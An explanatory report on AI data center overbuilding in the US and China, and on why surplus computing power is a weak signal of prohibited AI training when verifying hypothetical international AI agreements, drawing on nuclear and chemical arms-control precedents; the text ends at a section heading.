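# AI data center overbuilding and the reading of surplus computing power as a sign of prohibited AI work

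## What is being inferred when surplus computing power is read as a warning sign?

AI data center overbuilding is the construction of more computing capacity for artificial intelligence than customers currently pay to use. Investors worry about it because idle equipment loses money. It also matters to a small field of research on how states could check each other's compliance if they ever agreed to limit AI development. If a country had far more computing power than its commercial AI business seemed to need, it could be cheating, or its companies could simply have built too much.

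### Compute, capacity and use

Researchers call the computing power that trains or runs AI systems *compute*. Most of it comes from AI chips, processors specialised for AI work, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Huawei's Ascend line. Companies install them by the thousand in data centers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that Nvidia shipped half a million of its H100 chips in 2023 and would ship 1.5 to 2 million in 2024. Analysts measure the work of chips in chip-hours. A chip-hour is one chip available or working for one hour.

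AI data centers use computing power for training, which creates or improves a model, and for inference, which runs a finished model to answer requests. Much of the same hardware can do both, so an observer who counts the chips learns little about which activity is going on.

Capacity is the compute that a company or country could use if everything it had installed were working. Utilization is the share of that capacity in use, but analysts define it differently. They may measure the share of chips that customers have rented, the share of hours in which chips are busy, or the operations that chips perform as a share of their theoretical maximum. Baker and colleagues note that training runs commonly reach around 50% of the theoretical maximum, so a chip that is busy day and night can count as fully used or half used, depending on the definition.

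### The agreement that the sign presupposes

No international agreement limits AI development today, so claims about how states would verify one are about proposals. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider a hypothetical bilateral deal between the United States and China. Their three example goals are to locate AI chips, to confirm that known chips are not carrying out a training run above an agreed size, and to confirm that the results of tests on a model are authentic. Baker and colleagues add other hypothetical rules, including mandatory tests for dangerous capabilities, a halt to work on a model that poses unmanageable risks, and restrictions on models specialised for military purposes. They focus on large-scale activity, which they define as the use of thousands of high-end chips over several months.

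The institutions needed to take inventory of AI hardware are also missing. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examined which methods of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, could be applied to AI. Krawec found detailed inventories of the hardware in each data center conceptually sound but of low feasibility, because they would need a central body with the power to demand them.

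How much a surplus matters depends on the rule. If states capped the compute that each could own, a verifier (the state or body that checks compliance) would only need to establish how many chips each party had. Chips above the cap would break the rule whatever they were used for, so the verifier would not need to consider commercial demand. If the rule instead banned training runs above a certain size, owning chips would remain legal, and a surplus would be at most a clue that a party was using them for a banned run.

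### Four steps from a surplus to a suspicion

Suppose a state has joined an agreement of the second sort. It owns 500,000 AI chips and reports that its commercial AI business needs 200,000. The compute-mismatch inference leads from those two numbers to an accusation in four steps, each of which depends on an assumption.

1. The state declares its demand, here 200,000 chips. The assumption is that the figure is honest and complete, and that someone in the state is able to know it. Much of the demand arises inside private companies, which forecast it for their own purposes and often disagree.
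2. The verifier estimates capacity, here 500,000 chips. This assumes that the count covers everything and that the verifier can convert chips of different speeds into one unit. A missed data center makes the surplus look smaller, so a state that hides its chips well may show no surplus at all.
3. The verifier judges the gap of 300,000 to be too large. A gap is large only in comparison with a baseline, the level of capacity that counts as normal for a given declared demand. The assumption is that such a level exists and that the verifier knows it.
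4. The verifier attributes the gap to hidden work. This assumes that prohibited activity explains the spare chips better than anything else does. It also assumes that a cheating state would use the spare chips for its secret project, when it could instead slip the project in among the declared ones.

The size of the surplus depends heavily on how busy chips are assumed to be in a normal data center. Suppose a state owns 500,000 chips and its declared work would keep 200,000 of them busy around the clock. If chips are normally busy 80% of the time, the state needs 250,000 and has 250,000 to spare. If the normal figure is 50%, it needs 400,000 and the surplus falls to 100,000. At 40% there is no surplus, even though the state has the same chips and serves the same customers.

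A violation may also be small relative to the state's stock. A forbidden project on 10,000 chips would be large-scale by Baker and colleagues' definition but would use 2% of this state's chips. If it ran on the 200,000 declared chips, it would take up 5% of them, and a verifier who looked only at the 300,000 undeclared chips would miss it.

### Quantities and peaceful purposes in arms control

The idea of weighing a stock against a legitimate need is half a century old. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. Its members undertook never to produce or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, according to *Biological Weapons*, a guide from the UN's disarmament centre for Asia and the Pacific (UNRCPD). A vaccine laboratory can justify a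 small culture of a dangerous bacterium but would struggle to justify a tank of it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar test. The English text published by Japan's economy ministry, METI, counts all toxic chemicals as weapons except those intended for permitted purposes, and the exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion because a chemical's status depends on its intended purpose as well as the substance. *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, by the OPCW, which implements the convention, uses herbicides as an example. The convention does not specifically define them, but a herbicide used intentionally to harm people through its chemical action could still count as a chemical weapon.

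These precedents support the AI version less than they seem to. Both conventions make it a violation to hold an unjustifiable quantity. A rule about training runs doesn't prohibit holding 300,000 unexplained chips, so an inspector who finds them must still infer a violation.

Iran's uranium enrichment is the closer parallel, since diplomats there did infer a hidden purpose from excess capacity. Centrifuges raise the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, to a few per cent for most power reactors and to far higher levels for bombs. In November 2013 Iran and six world powers reached an interim deal under which a final settlement would fit Iran's enrichment programme to its "practical needs". *Iran's Centrifuges and Bushehr* (Hibbs, 2014) showed how to quantify those needs. Iran had one power reactor, at Bushehr, and a reactor of that type needs about 100,000 separative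 work units (the standard measure of enrichment effort) a year. Iran then had some 19,000 centrifuges, and Hibbs calculated that it would have needed slightly more than that to supply even a quarter of the reactor's fuel.

Iran's own estimate came in July 2014, when the head of its atomic energy organisation, Ali Akbar Salehi, put the annual need at 190,000 units, as ISNA's *Iran needs 190.000 enrichment SWUs for N. plant annual fuel* (2014) reported. He said this would take 19,000 centrifuges if each delivered 10 units a year, and rather more than 7,000 if each delivered 24. Days later the Carnegie Endowment (2014) calculated that the capacity Iranian leaders were claiming equalled about 240,000 of the first-generation machines Iran had actually installed, and judged that it did not "even remotely reflect" practical needs. The two estimates of one reactor's needs differed by a factor of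 almost two, and the machine count ranged from under 8,000 to 240,000 depending on the centrifuge model. AI chips likewise differ in speed from one generation to the next.

The deeper disagreement was over what counted as a need. Kimball and Davenport, in *Iran's Claims About Its Practical Needs for Uranium Enrichment*, pointed to the 1992 agreement in which Russia promised to supply Bushehr with fuel for the reactor's lifetime. On that reading, Iran had almost no need to make its own power-reactor fuel, and a few thousand of its oldest centrifuges would be more than enough. Hibbs added that Iran had neither the licence nor the quality controls to make fuel assemblies of the Bushehr design. Iranian officials replied that they had sought independence in nuclear fuel because Western powers meant to thwart them.

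Later statements about Iran treated the lack of civilian need as a reason to question its intent. In September 2025 France, Germany and the United Kingdom, together known as the E3 (2025), told the IAEA's board that Iran was the only state without nuclear weapons to have enriched uranium to 60%. They saw no credible civilian justification for that level and said it raised serious concerns about Iran's "true intent". The EU focused on the amount, finding no credible civilian justification for "such a quantity" of highly enriched uranium, and the E3 (2026) repeated the charge about enrichment in March 2026. The 60% figure makes this argument much stronger, because civilian power plants do not need uranium at that level. AI chips have no equivalent grade that separates commercial from prohibited use.

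### Why reactors were easier than chatbots

People could argue about Iran's need for enriched uranium in numbers for three reasons. First, Iran had few civilian uses for it, with only one power reactor and one research reactor that made medical isotopes. Second, a reactor's power rating and operating schedule largely determine how much enriched uranium it uses in a year. Third, Iran's needs were slow to change. Kimball and Davenport expected the first of any new Russian-built reactors to take a decade or more, and thought that Iran's fuel needs might grow in 15 or 20 years.

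There is no fixed basis for estimating how much computing power a country needs for AI. The same chips can serve chatbots, drug research, advertising or work unrelated to AI, and no engineering constant links the size of a country's economy to the number of chips it needs. A new product can change that need within months.

Even the easy case, Iran's enriched uranium, remained unresolved in November 2026, when Iran was still refusing to send the material abroad. The Russian-language news report *Иран не согласится на вывоз обогащенного урана за рубеж* (Церковный, 2026) relayed a further declared use for it, as fuel for nuclear-powered ships and submarines that Iran is designing. A state under pressure can widen its declared need in this way, and outsiders then have to argue about planned uses rather than existing reactors. The size of the stockpile has also become uncertain. The IAEA put the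 stock of 60% uranium at 440.9 kilograms before American and Israeli air strikes in June 2025, and RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026) notes that inspectors could not verify how much survived or where it is.

### Overbuilding as a confounder

A confounder here is another cause that produces the same observation and so weakens the inference. Iran's wish for independence in nuclear fuel was one, because such a wish would lead a government to build more centrifuges than its contracts required, whether or not it also wanted a bomb.

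Surplus computing power can come from speculative overbuilding as well as from prohibited AI work. A state might have 500,000 chips and a declaration that accounts for only 200,000 of them. Its cloud companies may have borrowed heavily and bought the other 300,000 for customers who have not arrived. Its provinces may have competed to open data centers without anyone checking who would rent them. Or its army may be training a forbidden model. A verifier who has only the declaration and the chip count cannot distinguish between these cases.

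If almost nobody built data centers without customers, a large surplus of computing power would be hard to explain innocently. The more common such overbuilding is, the less a surplus distinguishes a state that is cheating from one that planned badly, and the higher the risk of a false alarm.

### What the verification proposals rely on

The main proposals for checking compliance with an AI agreement, like the nuclear system they draw on, do not rest on estimates of need. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that states declare the amount and location of their nuclear material, and non-proliferation inspectors measure it, check the layout of facilities and investigate suspect sites. Negotiators used "practical needs" as a benchmark when setting a limit, while inspectors checked whether the material was where the state had said it was.

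Scher and Thiergart apply this to AI by proposing to locate the chips and then use compute accounting, in which a data center records what its chips did and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. In Baker and colleagues' version, a verifier would confirm that declared uses of compute are true and permitted, and that there are no undeclared uses on known chips or in hidden data centers. Two of their three accounting methods start from the hours when chips are active. Under these methods, a state would not have to explain the hours when its chips were demonstrably idle, so a country that has overbuilt could pass.

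Their paper does consider the plausibility of a declared use, in a list of 15 supplementary mechanisms. Under "sanity checks", they suggest asking whether an organisation's claimed activities fit its objectives and incentives. They write that it "could be suspicious" if a major AI company claimed to spend $1 billion of compute on weather simulations. At $2 an hour for an H100, the price they assume elsewhere, that sum buys 500 million chip-hours, or about 57,000 chips running continuously for a year. Weather simulation would be a convenient cover story because conventional simulations are not AI work, so the methods for checking a declared training run would not directly apply.

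Baker and colleagues call the mechanisms on this list "merely supplemental" because each is either too limited in scope to settle any part of the verification problem or clearly possible to circumvent even when a verifier applies it well. They include these mechanisms anyway because trying to evade a weak check may expose a cheater to a stronger one, such as a whistleblower.

The compute-mismatch inference relies more heavily on judgments of plausibility than the weather example does. In that example, one company with a well-known business makes a specific claim, which an inspector can question by asking the company to produce its forecasts. A national surplus consists of chips for which nobody has claimed any use, held by many owners who bought them for different reasons. The verifier first has to decide how many spare chips a whole country would plausibly own.

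## Do American technology companies build more than AI revenue justifies?

The United States is the country where outsiders have the best chance of agreeing on how much computing power is too much. Its largest technology companies are publicly traded, report their spending every three months and tell investors roughly what they will spend next.

### Spending in 2026 and plans for 2027

The largest cloud companies, known in the industry as hyperscalers, are chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Most analysts add Meta, which earns its money mainly from advertising. Their capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment, was just over $210 billion between July and September 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts that 84% above the same quarter of 2025.

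| Company | Spent, July to September 2026 | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Together | $210 billion | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

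Three of the four companies raised their spending plans during the year. Microsoft trimmed its plan, which stood at $175 billion in July, because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) compares Amazon's total with $128 billion in 2025. Not all of the money goes into AI. Amazon's total includes robots and satellites, and its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for about 65% of the third-quarter figure.

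By the end of October, the companies had given investors only general indications of their 2027 spending. Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expected a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks a combined total of $1 trillion is likely. Strategists at Goldman Sachs forecast $1.2 trillion for the five largest American hyperscalers, against a Wall Street consensus of $1.1 trillion, according to الاقتصادية's *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027* (2026). The research firm TrendForce expects spending by nine companies, four of them Chinese, to rise from $957 billion in 2026 to more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

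### Why estimates of AI revenue differ so much

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and filed a prospectus to sell shares on 26 October 2026, has the best-documented AI revenue. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, about 13.5 times that of a year earlier. For OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, there is only an outside estimate from the research firm Sacra, which put its revenue at $25 billion a year as of spring 2026. If Anthropic's second-half revenue only matched its first, the two companies would together take in about $58 billion a year.

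Estimates for the whole market are much further apart. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (2026) compares four figures for 2025, the largest of which is 40 times the smallest:

- The investment firm Menlo Ventures arrived at $37 billion. It surveyed 495 people who decide on technology purchases at American companies and asked which items in their budgets they regarded as generative AI.
- Adding up the AI sales of 68 suppliers worldwide, at their most recent annual pace, gives $100–135 billion.
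- IDC, a market research firm, got $307 billion by including the hardware and consulting that companies buy as part of an AI project.
- Gartner, another such firm, got $1.478 trillion. It counts the full price of any product with an AI feature, so a $1,200 phone whose camera has an AI filter adds $1,200.

Each figure is correct for what it covers. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* adds a stricter one for lenders who want to know what they can rely on. It includes only amounts that companies have reported to regulators or that executives have stated in dollars, and it counts each sale once. The total is $63 billion to $73 billion.

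Adding up AI companies' revenues can count the same dollar more than once, because the companies are one another's customers. CoreWeave rents out data centers full of AI chips, and in the spring of 2026 Microsoft supplied 67% of its revenue. Microsoft then resold that capacity to its own customers. A customer's dollar can therefore be counted as revenue at Microsoft, again at CoreWeave, and a third time at Nvidia when CoreWeave buys more chips. Nvidia's data center sales were running at about $249 billion a year, but much of that was the hyperscalers' capital expenditure, so the total is not evidence of ample AI revenue.

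Anthropic's finances are entangled with those of the cloud companies in the same way. Nearly half of its revenue passes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It also spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the half-year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), or about 55 cents for every dollar it earned. Some of that money is revenue for the cloud companies, which have to pay for their data centers out of it.

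Companies report some AI revenue under other categories. Better models may help Meta choose which advertisements to show, for example, and the gain would appear in its accounts as advertising revenue. Other AI revenue replaces money that a company already earned, so it does not help pay for new data centers. Growth in Google's search business slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 12% in the third, and *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes an investor who fears that AI is taking revenue from search.

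### How much revenue would pay for the spending

A company that builds a data center needs to earn back the cost with a return, much as a borrower repays a loan in equal yearly instalments. If it spends an amount *K*, wants a yearly return *r*, and expects the equipment to earn money for *n* years, the cash it needs each year is

*A* = *K* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

The four companies plan to spend slightly less than $750 billion in 2026. Under the formula, recovering $750 billion with a 10% return over five years requires about $198 billion a year in cash after running costs such as electricity and staff. If those costs take half of revenue (a 50% cash margin), the companies need about $396 billion of revenue a year for five years. Anthropic and OpenAI together bring in about a seventh of that.

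The required revenue depends heavily on how long the equipment keeps earning money. It rises to about $603 billion a year if the equipment earns for three years and falls to about $281 billion if it earns for eight. Google tells investors that its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years, which would require $344 billion a year.

Nobody can yet check which of these useful lives is right for the chips that companies bought in 2026, because those chips will not be six years old until 2032. Most chips still work after three years, but a chip stops being worth running when newer ones do the same work so much more cheaply that customers will no longer pay enough to cover its electricity and upkeep. When that happens depends on how fast chip designers improve their products and on whether customers still want older chips for undemanding jobs. A six-year life in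 a company's accounts is management's estimate of how long that will take.

The calculation simplifies in several ways, some of which make the companies look worse than they should and some better.

The calculation treats all $750 billion as AI spending on equipment with a single life. Google says about 65% of its technical investment in the third quarter went to servers and networking, and the rest to data centers that last between seven and 40 years. If all four companies split their spending that way, and the buildings lasted 20 years and the servers six, the required revenue would be about $286 billion a year. Part of the total is also for ordinary cloud business. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* estimated that $400–500 billion of the $690 billion planned by five companies (these four and Oracle) was additional spending on AI. If the companies spent $450 billion on equipment that lasted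 five years, they would need about $237 billion a year.

The calculation may also understate what the companies need, because it assumes that money starts to flow within a year. The same source gives the usual delay as 18 to 24 months. If the five years of earnings start two years late, the companies need $479 billion a year instead of $396 billion to make up for the longer wait. The formula also leaves out tax.

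The 50% margin is a defensible guess for a cloud company. AWS made an operating profit of $17.8 billion on sales of $46.0 billion in the third quarter, or 39%, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). That profit is after depreciation, so the cash margin must be higher. New AI business may be less profitable than the older services in that average. At a 30% margin, the five-year figure would be about $660 billion.

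The most important simplification is that the calculation counts only one year's spending, $750 billion. The companies will also have to earn back what they spend in 2027. If the four spend $1 trillion that year on the same terms, they will need about $528 billion of revenue a year on top of the $396 billion. If they spent $750 billion every year on equipment that lasts five years, they would eventually have five years' purchases in service at once and would need nearly $2 trillion of revenue a year to pay for them.

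Goldman's strategists estimated that the companies need much less, about $300 billion of annual AI revenue in the coming years, to break even. Breaking even takes less revenue than earning a 10% return. Recovering $750 billion over five years at a 50% margin, with no return, also takes $300 billion a year, though Goldman may have used different assumptions.

A verifier would start with declared revenue and calculate how much spending it could justify, the reverse of an investor's approach. The results below use the same formula, again assuming a 10% return and a 50% cash margin.

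| Measure of AI revenue | Justified spending, three-year life | Five-year life | Eight-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict count from filings and executives' figures, $63 billion | $79 billion | $120 billion | $169 billion |
| Sales of 68 suppliers, midpoint $123 billion | $153 billion | $233 billion | $328 billion |
| IDC, $307 billion | $382 billion | $582 billion | $819 billion |
| Gartner, $1,478 billion | $1.8 trillion | $2.8 trillion | $3.9 trillion |

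Spending of $750 billion is far too much by the two narrower measures, however long the chips last. By IDC's measure, it is too much if chips last five years but acceptable if they last eight. By Gartner's, the companies could justifiably have spent more than twice as much in every case. The table uses revenue from 2025 and early 2026, but companies build for the revenue they expect later, so it makes their spending look less justified than it is. It also shows how much room a state would have to defend its chip stock by choosing which revenue to declare.

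### The bubble debate

MacCarthy (2026), in *What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers*, accepts that data centers are full today but considers the shortage temporary. He thinks the industry is in a familiar kind of bubble, in which investors put more money into facilities for a new technology than customers will support, and prices then collapse until supply and demand balance again. This happened with railways and internet cables, and MacCarthy expects the AI version to be large enough to pull down share prices and overall economic activity. He adds that American policymakers have few tools to prevent it, because investors are free to put their money where they expect the best return, even if the combined result is a crash.

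The companies' finances give this some support. Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus what it spends on long-lived assets. By Fitzgerald's count, the four companies' combined free cash flow fell from $209 billion in the 12 months to September 2025 to $62 billion in the next 12 months. At Amazon, Google and Meta it was negative in the third quarter. A company with negative free cash flow has to draw on its savings or borrow, and by May bank analysts were projecting about $1.5 trillion of borrowing for AI infrastructure. If lenders lost confidence, building could stop even while customers still wanted more computing power.

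Investors were already nervous in October, when Alphabet, Google's parent, lost almost 13% of its market value, about $500 billion, in a day after reporting its results. Amazon's shares dropped about 7%. These falls are weak evidence of overbuilding because both companies missed analysts' forecasts for revenue and earnings, and Alphabet's investors were worried about search. Microsoft reported the same week that its cloud business had grown 48%, and its shares rose about 4%.

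Meta is the hardest case for those who think AI revenue justifies the construction. In the third quarter, its revenue rose 26% while its costs rose 68%, and its operating margin fell from 40% to 20% (Meta, 2026). Part of the cost increase came from legal settlements worth billions of dollars, according to *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Meta expects the cost of running its Muse models to fall more than tenfold within a year and says the business will be profitable once revenue reaches scale.

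The companies reply that they already have customers for this capacity. Amazon (2026) reported that sales at its cloud division, AWS, rose 39.3%, the fastest growth in nearly five years, and Google's cloud revenue more than doubled. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that demand still exceeded supply. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were taking up capacity almost as fast. He expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

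The largest technology companies can also afford mistakes that would have ruined earlier builders. Amazon's operations generated $168 billion of cash in the 12 months to September, 29% more than a year before. It chose to spend more than that, so its free cash flow was negative. Alphabet held $242.5 billion in cash and securities at the middle of the year, according to Rivkin's *Alphabet Inc (GOOG:NASDAQ)*. Smaller companies that borrow to build data centers and rent them to the giants are more fragile.

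MacCarthy's claim is about the years when the buildings now under construction will open, so much of this evidence doesn't bear on it. Data centers that are full in 2026 could still be empty in 2029. Fast revenue growth supports the companies' case better, but some of that growth comes from AI developers that are spending investors' money. Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, though its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash.

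A more basic problem with using these figures to check an agreement is that overspending and having spare chips are different things. A company may keep every chip busy and still lose money because it charges too little to recover what it paid, or it may leave a third of its chips idle and make a good profit on the rest. American data centers in the autumn of 2026 look closer to the first case, with busy chips and uncertain returns. An inspector would find little idle capacity there, even if MacCarthy turns out to be right about the investment.

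### Railways and fibre-optic cable

MacCarthy's two precedents show that companies sometimes build far ahead of demand without any hidden purpose. Britain's railway boom of the 1840s peaked in 1846, when Parliament passed 263 acts setting up new railway companies, with some 9,500 miles of proposed line. Companies never built about a third of the authorised railways. Some announced data centers also go unbuilt. MacCarthy cites a count of $260 billion in projects cancelled in 2026, and notes that some developers have requested the same electricity from several utilities at once. An analyst who measured a country's capacity by its announcements would therefore overestimate its surplus.

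Telephone and internet companies laid enormous amounts of fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. In 2002 the research firm TeleGeography estimated that only about 2.7% of the installed fibre was in use. The industry had relied on a widely repeated claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, but researchers at AT&T had found that it was doubling roughly every year. Over the same period engineers learned to send many colours of light down one strand, so each strand could carry far more than its buyers had assumed.

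AI companies are more exposed than telecom companies were on one measure, the ratio of revenue to capital expenditure. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* puts this ratio at about 28% at the peak of the telecom boom. For the hyperscalers' 2026 plans, it gets 9% using its strict count of AI revenue and 18% using the midpoint of suppliers' reported sales. The paper then allows for the delay between construction and revenue, and for spending that would have happened without AI. At the growth rates of spring 2026, the strict count could plausibly reach $250 billion by 2028, while recovering $450 billion of AI spending over five years would take about $237 billion of revenue a year. With both allowances the gap nearly closes, but only for 2026 equipment and only if revenue quadruples in about 30 months.

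Fibre is a poor comparison for judging a surplus of AI chips, because spare fibre is much cheaper. Most of the cost of a cable route is in digging the trench and getting permission to dig. Extra strands then add little to the cost, so it makes sense to bury many more than needed, and the 2.7% figure makes the waste look greater than it was. An idle AI chip costs as much as a busy one, so companies have much less reason to install dozens of spare chips for every one in use. If a country did so, over-optimism would be a weaker explanation than it was for fibre.

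Optical fibre that sat unused in 2002 could still carry video ten years later, and railway lines outlived the companies that built them. Chips lose most of their commercial value within a few years, so a company that realises it has too many has a strong reason to cut the price of its computing power or sell the chips. A surplus that lasted for years while its owners kept buying would need some further explanation, such as a government willing to bear the losses.

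A hyperscaler can also give unrented chips to its own researchers, who can always use more computing power to train and test models, whereas the owner of an unused cable could do little except wait for traffic. Chips used this way appear busy, and the commercial surplus becomes additional AI development, which an agreement would be trying to limit.

### Why a company builds before its customers arrive

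Data centers take so long to build that their owners have to estimate years in advance how much computing power they will need. Meta has a 20% stake in data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. It will start paying rent in Texas in 2028 and in Louisiana in 2029, so its managers had to estimate its needs for those years by 2026 at the latest. If their estimate is too low, they cannot quickly add capacity.

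Building early can be sensible even when a company thinks it may well be wrong about demand. Suppose a data center costs $10 billion and the company sees an even chance that demand will arrive in two years. The center will earn $24 billion after running costs if demand arrives and $2 billion if it doesn't. The average is $13 billion, so building now brings an expected gain of $3 billion. The company could instead wait two years and build only if demand had arrived, but rivals would by then have signed up many of the customers, and the center might earn only $14 billion. That is a gain of $4 billion with a probability of one half, or $2 billion on average. Building now is the better bet, even though it has an even chance of leaving the company with a nearly empty data center.

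The result depends on how much a latecomer loses. If the late center could still earn $17 billion, waiting would be the better choice, bringing $3.5 billion on average. Executives who believe that the market is forming now and that customers will stay with their first supplier will therefore build earlier than those who expect customers to switch freely. Jassy told investors that it might be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, but that the opportunity was not arriving that way.

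Spare capacity is also valuable because it lets its owner accept a large customer at short notice or launch a product that needs many chips at once. Economists call this option value. It rises with uncertainty, because an owner of spare chips gains from a surge in demand and loses only the cost of the chips if demand falls. Companies can get some of this value cheaply by constructing the building and securing power before ordering chips. An analyst who estimated a country's compute from the electricity supply of its data centers would then count chips that nobody had bought.

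Competition adds a surplus that no single company intends. Suppose four rivals each expect to win 40% of the same market and build for it. Together they have built for 160% of the market, so even if they forecast total demand correctly, more than a third of their capacity will have no customers. The rivals also read the same forecasts and buy from the same few chip suppliers, so their surpluses tend to appear at the same time. A verifier inspecting the country then would find a large national surplus, even though every company could explain its share with a genuine business plan.

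## Are China's AI data centers really idle?

American data centers in 2026 are mostly full. In China, reporters and industry officials have since 2024 described new data halls with few servers and little-used chips. China is therefore the main real example of a country with more computing power than its customers use. The most quoted figure, that up to 80% of new capacity is unused, is a poor guide to the size of the excess.

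### The 80% figure

In March 2025, Caiwei Chen of MIT Technology Review reported a claim that up to 80% of China's newly built computing resources remained unused. According to AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025), Chen cited Chinese news outlets for that figure. Chen also interviewed contractors, project managers and an executive at a company that sells GPU servers, and their accounts were evidence that many new centers stood empty.

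The claim changed as others repeated it. In TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers*, it was about "new data center capacity". According to 心智观察所 (2026), in *中国算力过剩是个伪命题*, the bank JPMorgan's 2026 report *Beyond the Benchmarks* mentioned an estimate that up to 80% of China's data centers might be idle. This version omitted the word "new" and gave a share of buildings instead of a share of computing resources.

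The unused share of new capacity can be much higher than the unused share of all capacity. If half of a country's capacity is new, 80% of the new half is unused and the older half is full, then 40% of the total is unused. Counting idle buildings instead of idle chips can mislead even more. If two centers have 10,000 busy chips each and eight have 500 idle chips each, eight of the ten centers are idle, but 20,000 of the 24,000 chips are working.

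心智观察所 objects that JPMorgan's line mixes different kinds of data center. The term can mean a hall that hosts companies' ordinary servers, a cloud computing site, a scientific supercomputer or an AI center built in the past few years. Ordinary servers are often nearly idle. *Tech war*, Pan's October 2024 article about a coming glut of AI data centers, cites a Chinese government research body's finding that privately owned servers used less than 5% of their central processors, which are general-purpose chips. The figure doesn't cover AI chips.

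The same essay accepts that many local AI centers have too little work, but argues that the 80% figure is not a valid measure of the problem.

### What the official counts cover

China had more than 500 AI computing centers in use by June 2026 and nearly 400 more under construction or planned, according to 赛格大道 (2026), in *全国500座智算中心*, which credits the National Data Administration. Other counts from that summer differ. 心智观察所 counted just over 500 centers in total, including those under construction and planned, while 科技四少 (2026), in *警惕算力泡沫*, wrote of nearly 300 projects in 29 provinces. The writers do not define an AI center, and a project can be anything from a working cluster to a signed plan. Sixth Tone's *Can China's Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?* reports that companies and governments announced over 500 projects between late 2023 and early 2024 alone.

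Officials measure capacity in PFLOPS, or quadrillions of calculations per second, by adding up the rated speeds of installed chips. *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (CCPIT, 2026) reports the National Data Administration's total for AI computing as 1.59 million PFLOPS at the end of 2025. *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* (郭, 2026), a commentary by a researcher at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, puts the total six months later at 2.185 million.

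The best usage figure comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute attached to the industry ministry. It counted about 3.8 billion chip-hours available in 2025 and 1.4 billion used, or 36.8%. This is more informative than the 80% claim because it compares use and capacity in the same unit. But press reports of the count do not specify which centers CAICT included, whether "used" means rented or running, or whether an hour on a slow chip counts the same as an hour on a fast one.

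The count of 3.8 billion chip-hours cannot cover all of China's AI chips, because it equals only about 434,000 chips available all year (8,760 hours each). CAICT's own study of AI computing centers, *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), quotes a market estimate that China bought more than 2.7 million AI accelerators in 2024 alone. Many of those may have been low-end chips, so capacity is a fairer check. The same study puts China's AI capacity in mid-2025 at 788,000 PFLOPS, and an Nvidia H100 delivers roughly one PFLOPS at the precision used for that total. Even if CAICT had converted everything into H100s, it should have found about 800,000 of them.

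Chips that technology companies own and use themselves are the most likely to be missing from the count, and they are probably busier than the rest. If the count covers 434,000 chips that are in use 36.8% of the time, and misses another million that are in use 70% of the time, utilization for the whole country would be about 60%. An analyst who estimated China's idle computing power by multiplying the official capacity by 63%, the idle share in the count, could be far off.

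Two other estimates seem to agree with CAICT's. The research institute of Inspur, a large server maker, puts average utilization at about 30%, and Zhang Jin of Tencent Cloud told an industry conference in Shanghai in 2026 that it was below 30%. 科技四少 presents the three figures as independent confirmation that 70 of every 100 yuan spent on computing power is wasted.

Zhang's 30% figure does not mean that 70% of chips are idle. He multiplies the average speed at which chips run, as a share of their rating (0.6), by how fully they are loaded (0.5). By this method a chip that worked all day at the average speed would score only 60%, so part of the missing 70% is lost speed on chips that have work. If CAICT's 36.8% counts hours alone, applying Zhang's 0.6 would lower it to about 22%, and the two figures are close partly because they measure different things. Tencent sells computing services in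 competition with local centers, which gives it a reason to stress their weaknesses.

CAICT's 2025 study gives no national average. It says that load varies widely and identifies centers built by local governments and state-owned investors as the ones that have yet to deliver their value. Some local centers do have high load. The one in Ningbo, on the east coast, had run above 80% since January 2023, and one in Lichuan, a small city in the mountains of Hubei province, passed 80% within three months of launching a service based on the DeepSeek models. CAICT chose these cases as models for others, so they show that local centers can reach high load but give little indication of how many do.

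### Five meanings of utilization

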